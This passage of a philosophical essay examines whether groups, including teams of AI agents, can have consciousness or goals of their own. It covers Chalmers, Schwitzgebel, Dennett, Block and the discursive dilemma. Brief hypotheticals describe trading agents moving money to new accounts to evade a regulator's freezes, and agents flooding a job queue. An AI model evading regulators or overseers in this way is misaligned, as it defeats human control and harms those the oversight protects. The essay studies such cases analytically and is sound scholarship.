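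The philosopher David Chalmers defended such systems in 1995, even though he thinks, unlike Dennett, that experience is something beyond function. He argues that, in our world, anything with your functional organisation would have experiences like yours.

1. Suppose that a silicon system could copy your brain neuron by neuron and feel nothing.
2. Replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. Your behaviour stays the same.
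3. Continue until no neurons are left. You are now the silicon system, so your experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way.
4. It might have disappeared all at once. In that case, a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none, which would be an odd law of nature.
5. Otherwise it faded. Halfway through, you might look at a bright red shirt, experience only a dull pink, and sincerely say that you saw bright red. Because your brain is still organised as it was, you would believe what you said. You would be thinking clearly and yet be wrong about nearly all your own experiences.
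6. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe, so he rejects the supposition in step 1.

The same reasoning applies if tiny people, or citizens linked by radio, replace the neurons. It does not prove that the crowd would feel anything, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people blinded by brain damage, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that these patients' reasoning or attention is impaired, whereas the person in step 5 is functioning perfectly. That makes fading hard to believe, though not impossible.

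The argument covers only systems that match a brain part for part. In Block's original nation, no citizen takes over the job of a neuron, and nobody could turn a brain into a company through small changes that preserve its organisation. Real groups therefore need a different argument.

### The United States as a candidate

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that if materialism is true, the United States probably has its own stream of experience, in addition to those of its people. He starts with animals and aliens that most materialists would accept as conscious, and gradually changes them into something like a country. He grants that the conclusion is bizarre, but replies that much of physics is too. A reader may prefer to give up materialism instead of accepting the conclusion.

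The first aliens are supersquids, whose brains are spread over a thousand tentacles. The tentacles communicate by light, and they can detach and hunt miles apart while the animal still thinks as a single mind. Supersquids make art and write philosophy about their own experience. It would be hard to explain why we are conscious and they are not, so a conscious being apparently does not have to be all in one place.

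Schwitzgebel next imagines the antheads, which look like woolly mammoths and move to Earth, where they attend schools and hold political office. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system, and none of them knows of Shakespeare, though the antheads love his plays. The antheads take about ten times as long as we do to think. They are a friendlier version of Block's crowd. Because we meet them as neighbours before we learn about the insects, it seems prejudiced to withdraw our verdict that they are conscious.

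He then lowers the level of intelligence required. Most materialists think rabbits are conscious, so a spread-out alien about as clever as a rabbit should count as conscious too. A country might be at least that clever. In an earlier draft, Schwitzgebel points out that the United States is densely interconnected, pursues goals, responds to its surroundings, and issues reports and criticisms about itself. He answers the objection that it is not a living organism by arguing that an android or a brain in a vat would not be one either, and that humans would not stop being conscious if they stopped reproducing.

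Schwitzgebel's argument is weakest where it moves from antheads to a country. No insect understands the sentences that an anthead speaks, so we credit the anthead with understanding them. But when the United States publishes a report about itself, officials have written and understood every sentence. Schwitzgebel could answer that a government's standards may stay the same for decades while its staff changes, a pattern that no single official accounts for. This is a reason to ascribe policies and perhaps beliefs to the country, but a much weaker reason to ascribe feelings to it.

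### Conscious members and conscious wholes

One way to resist the case for conscious groups is to deny that a conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. Putnam's rule about swarms of bees was such a principle, and Schwitzgebel complains that Putnam never justified it. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower rule that denies experience to a group only if its conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that even this rule may not exclude all existing groups.

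The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also rules out nested consciousness. It holds that a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information, which roughly means that the whole carries information its parts do not carry separately. When one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates the most is conscious. Christian List, whose conditions for agency appear earlier, used this theory in his 2018 article *What is it like to be a group agent?* to argue tentatively that companies, courts and states have no experiences, though he accepts that they can be agents. Human brains are far more integrated than the organisations people belong to, so if the theory is right, the people are conscious and the organisation is not. List concludes that a company lacks the kind of moral standing a person has.

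List's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on Tononi's disputed theory of consciousness. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many ballot measures that one more postal vote could make the electorate more integrated than any voter's brain. On Tononi's theory, every voter would then lose consciousness, although none would act any differently. The theory also credits a simple light sensor with a tiny amount of consciousness. Someone who rejects the theory for these reasons can still agree with List that the members of an organisation exchange very little information compared with the neurons of a brain.

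This difference matters for teams of language models. The supersquid's tentacles stay as closely connected when detached as when attached, and the anthead's insects respond to one another's individual nerve impulses. Subagents in a typical AI team exchange short messages. If Schwitzgebel's aliens are plausible candidates for experience because their parts are closely connected, current AI teams are poor candidates, even if each model in the team were conscious.

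It is not even clear what the conscious member would be. The philosopher Jonathan Birch pointed out in 2025 that people who feel they are talking to one lasting companion are under an illusion, because different data centres may handle successive steps of the conversation. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their 2026 work on collective agency by asking only what causes a group's behaviour, which can have an answer whether or not anything in the group has experiences.

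### Which mental states people ascribe to companies

Block's argument relies on the intuition that the nation of China would not be conscious. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz investigated whether ordinary people share this intuition. They asked participants to rate sentences about a made-up company, Acme Corp., on a seven-point scale from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". In some sentences, the company believed, wanted, intended, knew or decided something. In others, it felt great joy or excruciating pain, or vividly imagined a purple square. Every sentence of the first kind got a higher average rating than any sentence of the second kind. In a further experiment, people found it more natural to say that the company was upset than that it was *feeling* upset.

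Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe beliefs and goals to groups but resist ascribing experiences to them. Later researchers questioned this. Adam Arico found that people were more willing to say that a company felt something when the sentence gave more context, such as what the company was upset about. This could have affected Knobe and Prinz's results, because they had given more context in some sentences than in others. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery argued that most people do not divide mental states into those with a felt quality and those without one. In their studies, non-philosophers tended to say that a simple robot could see red but not feel pain, although philosophers usually count both as experiences.

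In 2010, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that participants in Hong Kong were more willing than those in the United States to ascribe feelings to groups. If the intuition behind Block's example varies between cultures, it is weaker evidence about what groups could feel. The finding does not show that groups feel anything, because a ratings study measures how people talk and think about companies.

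The high ratings for beliefs and goals are open to a similar doubt. Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols argued in 2013 that people often understand a sentence about a company's mental states as a sentence about its members. Someone who says that Acme wants a new image may mean only that its managers want one. If so, everyday talk about what companies want is little evidence that a company can have a goal of its own.

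## Goals without experience: the intentional stance applied to groups

The way people talk about companies may be poor evidence that companies have goals, but we can also ascribe a goal to a company and see how well this predicts what it does. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. He claims that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by assuming that it has them. This test depends only on predicting behaviour, so a group could pass it without feeling anything.

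### Two ways to predict an arrival

To take the intentional stance towards something, we assume it is a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. To take the physical stance, we predict its behavior from what it is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips.

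Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who is so good at physics that he has never needed to think of humans as having minds. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks the caller whether he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss, then tells him to buy some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but he has to calculate a vast number of physical interactions, including those that slow the car at a junction five miles away, preventing a crash. He cannot understand how the human made the prediction from so little information.

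When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martian can predict every movement of the broker's fingers, but he does not see that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, a company's order for steel has the same effect whichever employee sends it, so we can describe how the company buys steel without mentioning any particular employee.

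### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains in what sense beliefs and goals are real. He uses the example of a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the dots that break it takes far fewer. As random errors accumulate, the list grows until using the rule no longer saves any bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody ever finds that description.

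Ascribing goals can greatly shorten a description. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rule is simple, but a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move from the physical stance, we would have to apply the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. From the intentional stance, we ask what a player who wanted to win would do in that chess position. This saves nearly all the work, though we will sometimes be wrong because the program may play badly.

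### From prediction to group goals

The intentional stance suggests a short argument for group goals:

1. A system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it is indispensable to predicting what it does.
2. Some organised groups are predictable only if we ascribe goals to them.
3. So some groups have goals.

List defends a similar argument about explanation and gives firms and states as examples. A sceptic may say that the goals of firms and states are only shorthand for those of their members. But first we need to know whether anything has a goal just because attributing one to it successfully predicts its behaviour.

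On Dennett's view, a goal is indispensable if we would miss a real pattern by leaving it out. He says that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. This avoids problems with two other definitions. If a goal were indispensable only when nobody could do without it, even humans would have no goals, because the Martian can predict everything by physics. If it were enough that *we* cannot do without it, a company could lose its goals when a cleverer observer arrived.

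The philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes this more precise in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. In all of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. Similarly, a company might cut its prices, lobby a ministry and buy a rival, and these actions might be connected only by the fact that they all protect its market share.

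Even then, we may be unable to say exactly what the goal is. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman, Ella, differently but both usually predict her well. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown does with his own wrong predictions. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation was right. Two analysts could likewise disagree about whether a company wants profit or growth, and both predict it well. So claiming that a group has a particular goal its members lack takes more evidence than claiming that it has some goal.

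### Goals that come too cheaply

We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder than that. Dennett accepts this as a minimal case of belief. The thermostat's states are barely about temperature, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. He then imagines adding an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy fuel. Each addition makes the device less suited to other jobs and its states more clearly about the warmth of the room. Dennett sees no point at which real belief begins.

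Bennett's condition appears to exclude the ordinary thermostat, since a single mechanism explains everything it does. The same would be true of a group of software agents that only added servers when traffic rose and removed them when it fell. We could call the group's target a goal, but we should not expect it to look for another way to reach that target if we blocked the usual one.

A worse problem is that we can make a goal fit anything if we choose the goal afterwards. Dennett pointed out in an Oxford lecture that his lectern could pass for a rational agent that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew it would not move, so ascribing the belief and desire predicts nothing new. His account of patterns also rules it out, because "it does not move" is a shorter description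 than one that adds a belief and a desire.

A goal that fits what a group has done may not predict what it will do in new conditions. For example, we could say that the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue together wanted congestion. If they did, they should also try to clog a system with plenty of bandwidth, whereas their individual aims suggest that they would just run their jobs. An observer should therefore name a group's goal in advance and test it in new conditions. Causal models offer a formal way to rule out goals that fit trivially.

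### Block's lookup-table machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would behave intelligently without being intelligent. His target is the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. A typist can produce only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Programmers could, in principle, list everything the judge might type first and write a sensible reply to each message. They could then do the same for everything the judge might type next, and so on until they had covered the full hour of conversation.

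In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block imagines a machine whose programmers have written down what his Aunt Bubbles would say in reply to a judge. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", the machine looks up her answer, which is to ask her nephew, the professor. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a jukebox". It is even simpler than the nation of China, because it only looks up finished replies, while China's citizens carry out a table of changing inner states.

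Block argues that the same method could control a robot that acted as a person would in any situation, because an intelligent being's senses might deliver only a finite number of distinct signals in a given time. We could predict such a robot very well by ascribing goals to it. If Block is right that a machine of this kind has no mental states, the robot would not have those goals, so successful prediction is not enough for having a goal.

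Nobody could build the machine, because an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, on a rough estimate that Block discusses, and that is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Dennett refuses to take such cases seriously. Suppose, he says, that physicists found an object that attracted iron but lacked the internal structure of a magnet. They would have bigger worries than what to call it, because their science relies on magnetic behavior and that structure occurring together. Similarly, he thinks that a believer must have a suitable inner structure and that a brain full of sawdust could not have beliefs.

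Block reports that Dennett also suggested amending the definition to require that an intelligent system respond sensibly without explosive growth in how much it has to search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the amended definition depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He adds that human brains may only postpone this growth, in which case a strict version of the rule could exclude us too.

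Block is right about the definition, but his lookup machine is no reason to doubt that real groups have goals. No real organisation could store an answer for every situation, so one that copes well with situations nobody foresaw must be doing something more complex than looking up answers.

Another of Block's examples raises a more practical problem. Jones seems to be a chess genius when he plays two grandmasters at once, because he copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Similarly, a company could seem shrewd because it follows a consultant's plan, and a team of subagents could get its whole strategy from the lead agent. Successful prediction may show that someone has a goal without showing who has it. A better premise would be that a system has a goal if ascribing the goal to it captures a pattern we would otherwise miss and the system's own flexible processing produces that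 pattern.

### Searle's "as if" goals

John Searle, who devised the Chinese Room, would reject even the improved premise. He distinguishes the intrinsic intentionality of minds, whose thoughts and desires really are about things, from "as if" intentionality. A thirsty person wants water, but when we call a lawn thirsty, we mean only that it looks as if it wanted water. Searle argues that if "as if" goals counted as real ones, nearly everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill acts as if it were trying to reach the bottom. Someone who agrees with him could say that companies and teams of AI agents have only "as if" goals.

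Dennett admits that his examples are varied, and they include an electrician who told him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. But he thinks that anyone who tried to separate the real believers from the "as if" ones would either never finish or have to draw an arbitrary line. In the 1990s he worked with engineers who were building a humanoid robot called Cog. Dennett says the engineers would care about intrinsic intentionality only if a robot without it would blunder about or fail to learn. If Cog could find a thorn in its finger, recognise it as bad and pull it out, it would be hard to persuade them that anything was missing.

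Even if Searle is right that "as if" goals differ from real ones, they can still help engineers predict and influence what a system does. Dennett gives the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour does. He concludes that beliefs have causal power, because changing what people believe changes what they do. We could test a group's goal similarly, for example by rewriting a company's charter and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match, whoever works there. If it does, calling the goal "as if" gives us no reason to ignore it.

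### Block's citizens and AI subagents

The people in Block's nation of China and the subagents in an AI team each do a small part of a larger job, but the two groups differ in ways that affect whether the whole could have goals of its own.

| | Block's citizens | AI subagents |
|---|---|---|
| What each member does | Carries out one fixed rule | Interprets instructions in ordinary language |
| Influence of members' own aims | None, if they do their jobs | Their tasks and trained values affect the result |
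| What the whole copies | One person's mind | No existing mind |
| Who can see the state of the whole | Everyone | Often only the lead agent |

A team is more resilient when its members can interpret instructions. If a citizen fell ill, nobody would carry out their entry in the table, and the robot might malfunction. But when a subagent fails, another may notice and find a different way to do the work. The team can therefore keep pursuing a goal through disruptions its designers never planned for, which strengthens the case for treating it as an agent.

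The subagents' ability to understand their work weakens the case for a goal that belongs only to the team. When the citizens of a nation jointly control a robot that reaches for a cup of tea, none of them needs to want the tea or even know that there is a cup, so if anything wants tea, it is the whole system. But when a code review team finds a security flaw, one of its subagents was looking for security flaws. The members' own intelligence and aims may therefore explain everything the team does.

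The citizens have their own aims, such as getting home for dinner, but these do not affect the robot as long as everyone follows the rules. In an AI team, the members' aims help determine the result. But if those aims conflict and the team still behaves consistently, its organisation may explain that behaviour better than any member's aim does.

The nation copies your functional organization, so a machine functionalist must grant that it has your goals. This argument doesn't work for a team of subagents because there is no original to compare it with, and we have to find its goals by observing what it does.

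Because the team is not a copy, Block's point about winces has less force against it. An unplanned strategy that emerges from many models working together is hard to dismiss as imitation, although the models' training data contains many descriptions of how companies behave.

A team that has no lead agent and works from a shared store of findings is more like the nation, whose citizens all respond to the same display. Suppose we replaced its members, one at a time, with models that had different trained values, and the team kept working towards the same result. The goal would then be hard to find in any particular member, just as the order for General Motors shares does not depend on any particular broker.

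Block's nation is the clearer example of a group with a goal that no member has, but only because he stipulated that it duplicates a person. Experiments are needed to find out whether any real AI team has such a goal.

### Why doubts about feelings leave goals open

Block's Absent Qualia Argument gives us a reason to doubt that the nation feels pain. To conclude that it also wants nothing, we would have to assume that only something capable of experience can have goals. Searle holds a similar view, that a state is genuinely mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Anyone who agrees with him and thinks that groups cannot be conscious should deny that groups have real goals.

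People who reject Searle's premise can doubt that a group feels anything and still accept that it has goals. They can point out that psychologists often explain behaviour by mental processes that people are unaware of. In Lackner and Garrett's experiment, for example, listeners were influenced by a sentence they could not report. Searle would say that such processes are only events in the brain unless they could become conscious. Block's example does not settle this disagreement about what makes a state mental.

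Whether a group has feelings would matter a great deal to how we should treat it, for instance in deciding whether to shut it down. But the harm it might do to others depends on its goals, beliefs and abilities. Suppose a team of trading agents moves its money to a new account whenever a regulator freezes the old one. To predict where the money will go next, the regulator needs to know what the team is trying to achieve, but not whether it feels frustrated.

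## How a group can adopt what every member rejects

A group of three people who vote by majority can reach a conclusion that every member rejects, even if each of them reasons perfectly.

### Three judges and three employees

People first noticed the problem in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. Judge A thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. Judge B thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade but the contract was never valid. Judge C thinks the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. So A and B find the defendant not liable, and C disagrees.

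If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote separately on the two legal questions, A and C outvote B to find the contract valid, and B and C outvote A to find a breach. The law then requires the court to find the defendant liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this conflict the doctrinal paradox.

List names the two methods in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a group votes on the conclusion and takes no collective view of the reasons. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on each reason and derives the conclusion logically from the results.

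In the court example, C at least agrees that the defendant is liable, but *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a case in which nobody agrees with the result. The workers in an employee-owned company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

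| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee rejects one of the three reasons and therefore opposes the sacrifice. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group unanimously keeps the pay rise. Under the premise-based procedure, the chair asks for a show of hands on each reason. Each reason passes by two votes to one, so the group gives up the pay rise. Everyone has voted sincerely and reasoned logically.

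This result requires at least three reasons. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that member accepts both reasons and therefore the conclusion, as C does in the court. With three reasons, there may be no member who belongs to all three majorities.

A group can also reject something every member wants. List imagines a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat. Some care about its beauty, others about its rare species, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. Any one of these reasons would be enough to justify protection, but a majority rejects each of them. If the legislators used the premise-based procedure, they would leave the habitat unprotected.

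### Three AI reviewers

A team of AI agents could produce the same pattern of votes as the employees. Suppose three AI reviewers examine a new product, and an orchestrator releases it if a majority finds it secure, a majority finds it reliable and a majority finds it lawful. Reviewer A thinks it is unreliable, B thinks it is insecure and C thinks it is unlawful, but each is satisfied on the other two points. All three would therefore refuse to release the product, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so the system releases it.

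Whether every member of this team rejects the release depends on the orchestrator. If it is a short program that counts votes, it has no opinion, and all the members with opinions are against release. If it is a language model that reads the three results and concludes that the product should go out, one member favours release. That orchestrator might change its mind if it knew that the reviewers oppose release, but in this set-up nobody asks them about the release itself.

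The system's decision could still be right even though all three reviewers oppose it. If the majority is right about each condition, the product is fine and all three reviewers are wrong about it. But each reviewer has reported a different serious fault, and majority voting discards all three warnings. A cautious developer would look into them before the release.

### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

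Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' majority views on every issue, or it can make sure that its own views are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both. One might hope that some cleverer rule than majority voting would do both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule can if it meets three modest-looking conditions:

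- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of rational opinions that the members might have.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which opinions. If two members swapped all their opinions, the result would be the same.
- **Systematicity:** the group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

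The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgements meet three standards. They are complete, so the member accepts either each proposition or its negation; consistent, so the member never accepts both; and deductively closed, so the member accepts whatever follows, among the propositions under discussion, from those already accepted. They prove that no rule satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always gives the group judgements that meet the same three standards.

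To see why, notice that anonymity and systematicity together leave only one thing that can matter, which is how many members support a proposition. If two propositions have equal support, the group must accept both or neither. Now take three members with these opinions:

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No | Yes |
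| Number in favour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

P, Q and "not (P and Q)" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply "P and Q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it does not accept the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group does not accept, so the rule fails in both cases.

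The same reasoning works for five, seven, or any larger odd number of members. We add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to every column in the table, so columns that had equal support still do. For an even number of members, we let half accept "P and Q" and half reject it. The group must then accept both that statement and its negation, or neither.

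This proof does not depend on how many votes a proposition needs, so it holds for a two-thirds majority, a unanimity rule and even a rule under which the minority wins.

### What each way out costs

Groups do manage to make decisions, so they must give up something that the theorem requires. List and Pettit describe six options.

| What the group gives up | What it does instead | What this costs |
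|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Encourages members to agree more, so that majority voting gives consistent results | Fails if members remain too divided |
| Anonymity | Lets one member or a few members decide | The others lose their equal say |
| Systematicity | Votes on some propositions and derives the rest from them | May overrule a majority, or everyone, on the rest; members may disagree about which propositions come first |
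| Completeness | Adopts only views with very high support | Leaves many questions undecided |
| Consistency | Accepts every majority view and all that follows from those views | The group contradicts itself |
| Deductive closure | Accepts every majority view but ignores what follows | The group's views are a poor guide to action |

List and Pettit consider the last two options unworkable. The other four differ in whether the group can disagree with all its members.

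When members agree more, the group's opinions can stay close to one member's. Suppose an odd number of members can line up so that, on every issue, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The middle member then belongs to every majority, so a group that decides by majority vote adopts exactly that member's opinions. A group also adopts one member's opinions when it gives that member full authority, as in an AI team whose lead agent makes every final decision.

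Requiring high support also ensures that at least one member agrees with every view the group adopts. If there are *k* issues, List and Pettit's threshold is a share of the votes greater than (*k* − 1)/*k*. Fewer than one member in *k* then opposes each adopted view, so even if the opponents are different people every time, at least one member opposes none of the views. The employees have four issues to decide, so a view would need more than three quarters of the votes, which means all three employees. They agree only that they should not give up the pay rise, so that would be the group's only decision.

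The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. It keeps the group consistent, gives every member an equal vote and still produces a decision, but every member may reject that decision. Of the four workable options, it is the most promising source of a goal that no member holds.

### From one verdict to a lasting policy

Pettit argues that the employees' procedure gives the group an intention as well as a verdict. Once the employees have voted on the three reasons, the chair can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise, even though no employee intends the group to do so at that moment. The employees will soon form their own intentions, because the group can act only through them, but these result from the group's intention and do not constitute it.

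The company gives up one pay rise and makes one purchase, which is still a long way from the kind of goal that would make a group agent hard to correct. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates what a one-off action lacks with the example of people on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about how they are organised determines what they would do if they were hiking and the child were on a crumbling cliff. A company, however, has procedures for working out what to do when its circumstances change.

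In the 2003 paper, Pettit explains how a group with a lasting purpose comes to have stable views. A tug-of-war team can just pull, but a political party or a business has to discuss what to do, and so it builds up a record of past judgements. Eventually it faces a new question to which only one answer is consistent with that record. If it ignores the record, its actions will conflict, and its members and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. It can restore consistency by withdrawing an earlier judgement, but if it did so every time, nobody could rely on what it said. Past judgements must therefore often settle new questions, even when most members would now prefer a different answer.

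Pettit's example is a party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it must decide whether to increase other spending. Each member may have a consistent budget in mind, but a majority may still support the increase. An opinion poll could find that the public wants lower taxes and more spending on everything, and we would not accuse the public of breaking its word, but a party that promised all of this would be ridiculed. Unless the party is willing to borrow, it must cut other spending or break a promise.

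Yet one of the three members of Pettit's party wanted exactly this programme of no tax rise, more defence spending and less spending on everything else. Pettit's example shows how earlier votes can bind a group, but not how a group can acquire a policy that none of its members chose.

We can get such a policy by spreading the employees' pattern of votes over several months. Suppose a furniture company has three directors. In January, A and B vote to keep prices low. In April, A and C vote to keep all the staff. In July, B and C vote never to borrow. Costs then rise, and the only way to honour all three commitments is to use cheaper wood. None of the directors wants this. A would rather borrow, B would rather cut staff and C would rather raise prices. But the company's past votes require cheaper wood, and will do so again the next time costs rise. If a supplier closes, the managers will look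 for another cheap one.

This looks much more like a goal, because the company keeps pursuing it and adapts to obstacles. It is also hard to remove. Two directors still support each of the three commitments, so a vote to repeal any one of them would fail. All three directors would vote against cheap wood, but they would then have to agree on which commitment to break. A rule that let unanimous votes prevail would block the policy, but it would not determine what the directors should do instead.

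The policy is an imperfect example of a goal that no member holds, because the company wants cheap wood only as a means of keeping its commitments, and two directors support each commitment. Human directors would probably also notice what was happening and strike a bargain. A team of AI agents might be slower to notice if each new agent read the earlier decisions from a shared log and treated them as fixed instructions.

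### Programmes that nobody voted for

A group can end up with a programme that nobody chose even if the issues have no logical connection. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) studies referendums in which people vote yes (Y) or no (N) on several propositions at once. If three people vote YYN, YNY and NYY on three propositions, each proposition passes by two votes to one. The outcome is YYY, a combination that nobody voted for.

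These are the same votes the employees cast on their three reasons, in a different order. But the employees also had a view on the conclusion that followed from those reasons, and all of them rejected it. We cannot tell from the ballots whether the three voters reject YYY. Someone who voted YYN might be happy for the third proposition to pass too, or might think that all three together would bankrupt the state. If they voted sincerely, we know only that YYY was nobody's first choice.

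With four propositions, the outcome can be the exact opposite of the most common ballot. In a preprint of the paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give an example with eleven voters, translated here from parties and offices into yes and no votes. Three people vote NNNN. The other eight each vote yes on three propositions and no on one, with two people opposing each proposition. Every proposition passes by six votes to five, so the outcome is YYYY, although nobody voted for it and NNNN was the most common ballot.

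The preprint also describes a real election, in November 1990, when California put 28 statewide propositions on the ballot. Brams and his co-authors examined images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that no voter had chosen the combination of answers that won there. This is not very surprising, because there are about 268 million ways to answer yes or no to 28 questions, and more than 99 per cent of them must have received no votes.

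The results for just three of the propositions, which asked voters to approve borrowing for environmental projects, are more informative. The first and third passed and the second failed, but fewer than 6 per cent of voters chose that combination, while 26 per cent voted yes to all three and 25 per cent voted no to all three. Similarly, in 1993 President Clinton won the US House of Representatives votes on both his budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both.

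The results don't show that the voters of Los Angeles County collectively wanted a mixed environmental policy. Pettit would count them as a mere aggregate, because they cannot check their answers against one another and nobody can hold them to a consistent view. A government that had to carry out the results would be a better candidate for an agent. Its programme could be one that hardly any voter had chosen, although the officials who ran it might well come to support it.

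### How a group's views depend on its members' views

In all these examples, as Pettit insists, the members and their rules fully determine what the group does. If we copied every member's judgements and their willingness to follow the group's procedure, we would also copy the group's judgements and intentions. Philosophers say that the group's attitudes *supervene* on facts about the members, which means that the group's attitudes can't change unless something about the members changes.

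But we cannot always work out the group's view on a question from the members' views on that question alone. Suppose three other employees all think that the danger is trivial, the safety measure useless and the loss of pay unbearable. They would all oppose the pay sacrifice, as Pettit's employees do. If both groups used the premise-based procedure, though, only Pettit's employees would make the sacrifice.

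In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit call this kind of dependence holistic. The members' attitudes, taken together, fix the group's attitudes, but their attitudes to a single proposition do not generally fix the group's attitude to it. The 2002 theorem helps to explain why. Systematicity requires the group to settle each proposition separately, and a group that does so cannot always be rational if it also treats its members equally and accepts any rational opinions they hold. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* draws on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining preferences to explain why no similar impossibility theorem follows when a group's views depend on its members' whole sets of opinions.

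The premise-based procedure is only a simple example of holistic dependence. List and Pettit point out that a group can also keep its verdict on the conclusion and give up one of the reasons. The employees could refuse the pay sacrifice, as they all wish, and record the group's view that the safety measure would not be effective, although two of them think it would. The group would still hold a view that most of its members reject, but on a different question. The members also don't all have to vote on everything. Pettit notes that in most organisations the full membership decides only general matters and leaves the rest to committees and officers, some of whom may have the job of resolving contradictions.

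So a company or an AI team may have views of its own even if it never votes on premises. It could keep those views consistent by another method, as long as that method takes account of how the questions bear on one another.

Anyone who knew the release rule and the three AI reviewers' nine answers about security, reliability and lawfulness could predict with certainty that the system would release the product. But a tester who asked each reviewer only whether to release it would hear three refusals and wrongly predict that the system would not release it.

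Philosophers disagree about what this implies for group agency. List and Pettit infer from holistic dependence that we cannot readily reduce group agents to individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) rejects this inference as invalid, and Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, deny that the conditions in List and Pettit's argument naturally describe real groups.

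## Whether group agents are real or shorthand for their members

A person can accept that a voting rule may commit a company to something none of its employees wants, and still deny that the company is an agent. "The company intends to give up the pay rise" might just be shorthand for facts about three employees and their voting rule.

### The argument from explanation

List argues that some groups are agents in their own right because we cannot make sense of what they do without treating them as agents. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, he says, we are provisionally justified in believing that it really has that property. We believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. The justification is only provisional because a better theory might do without the property.

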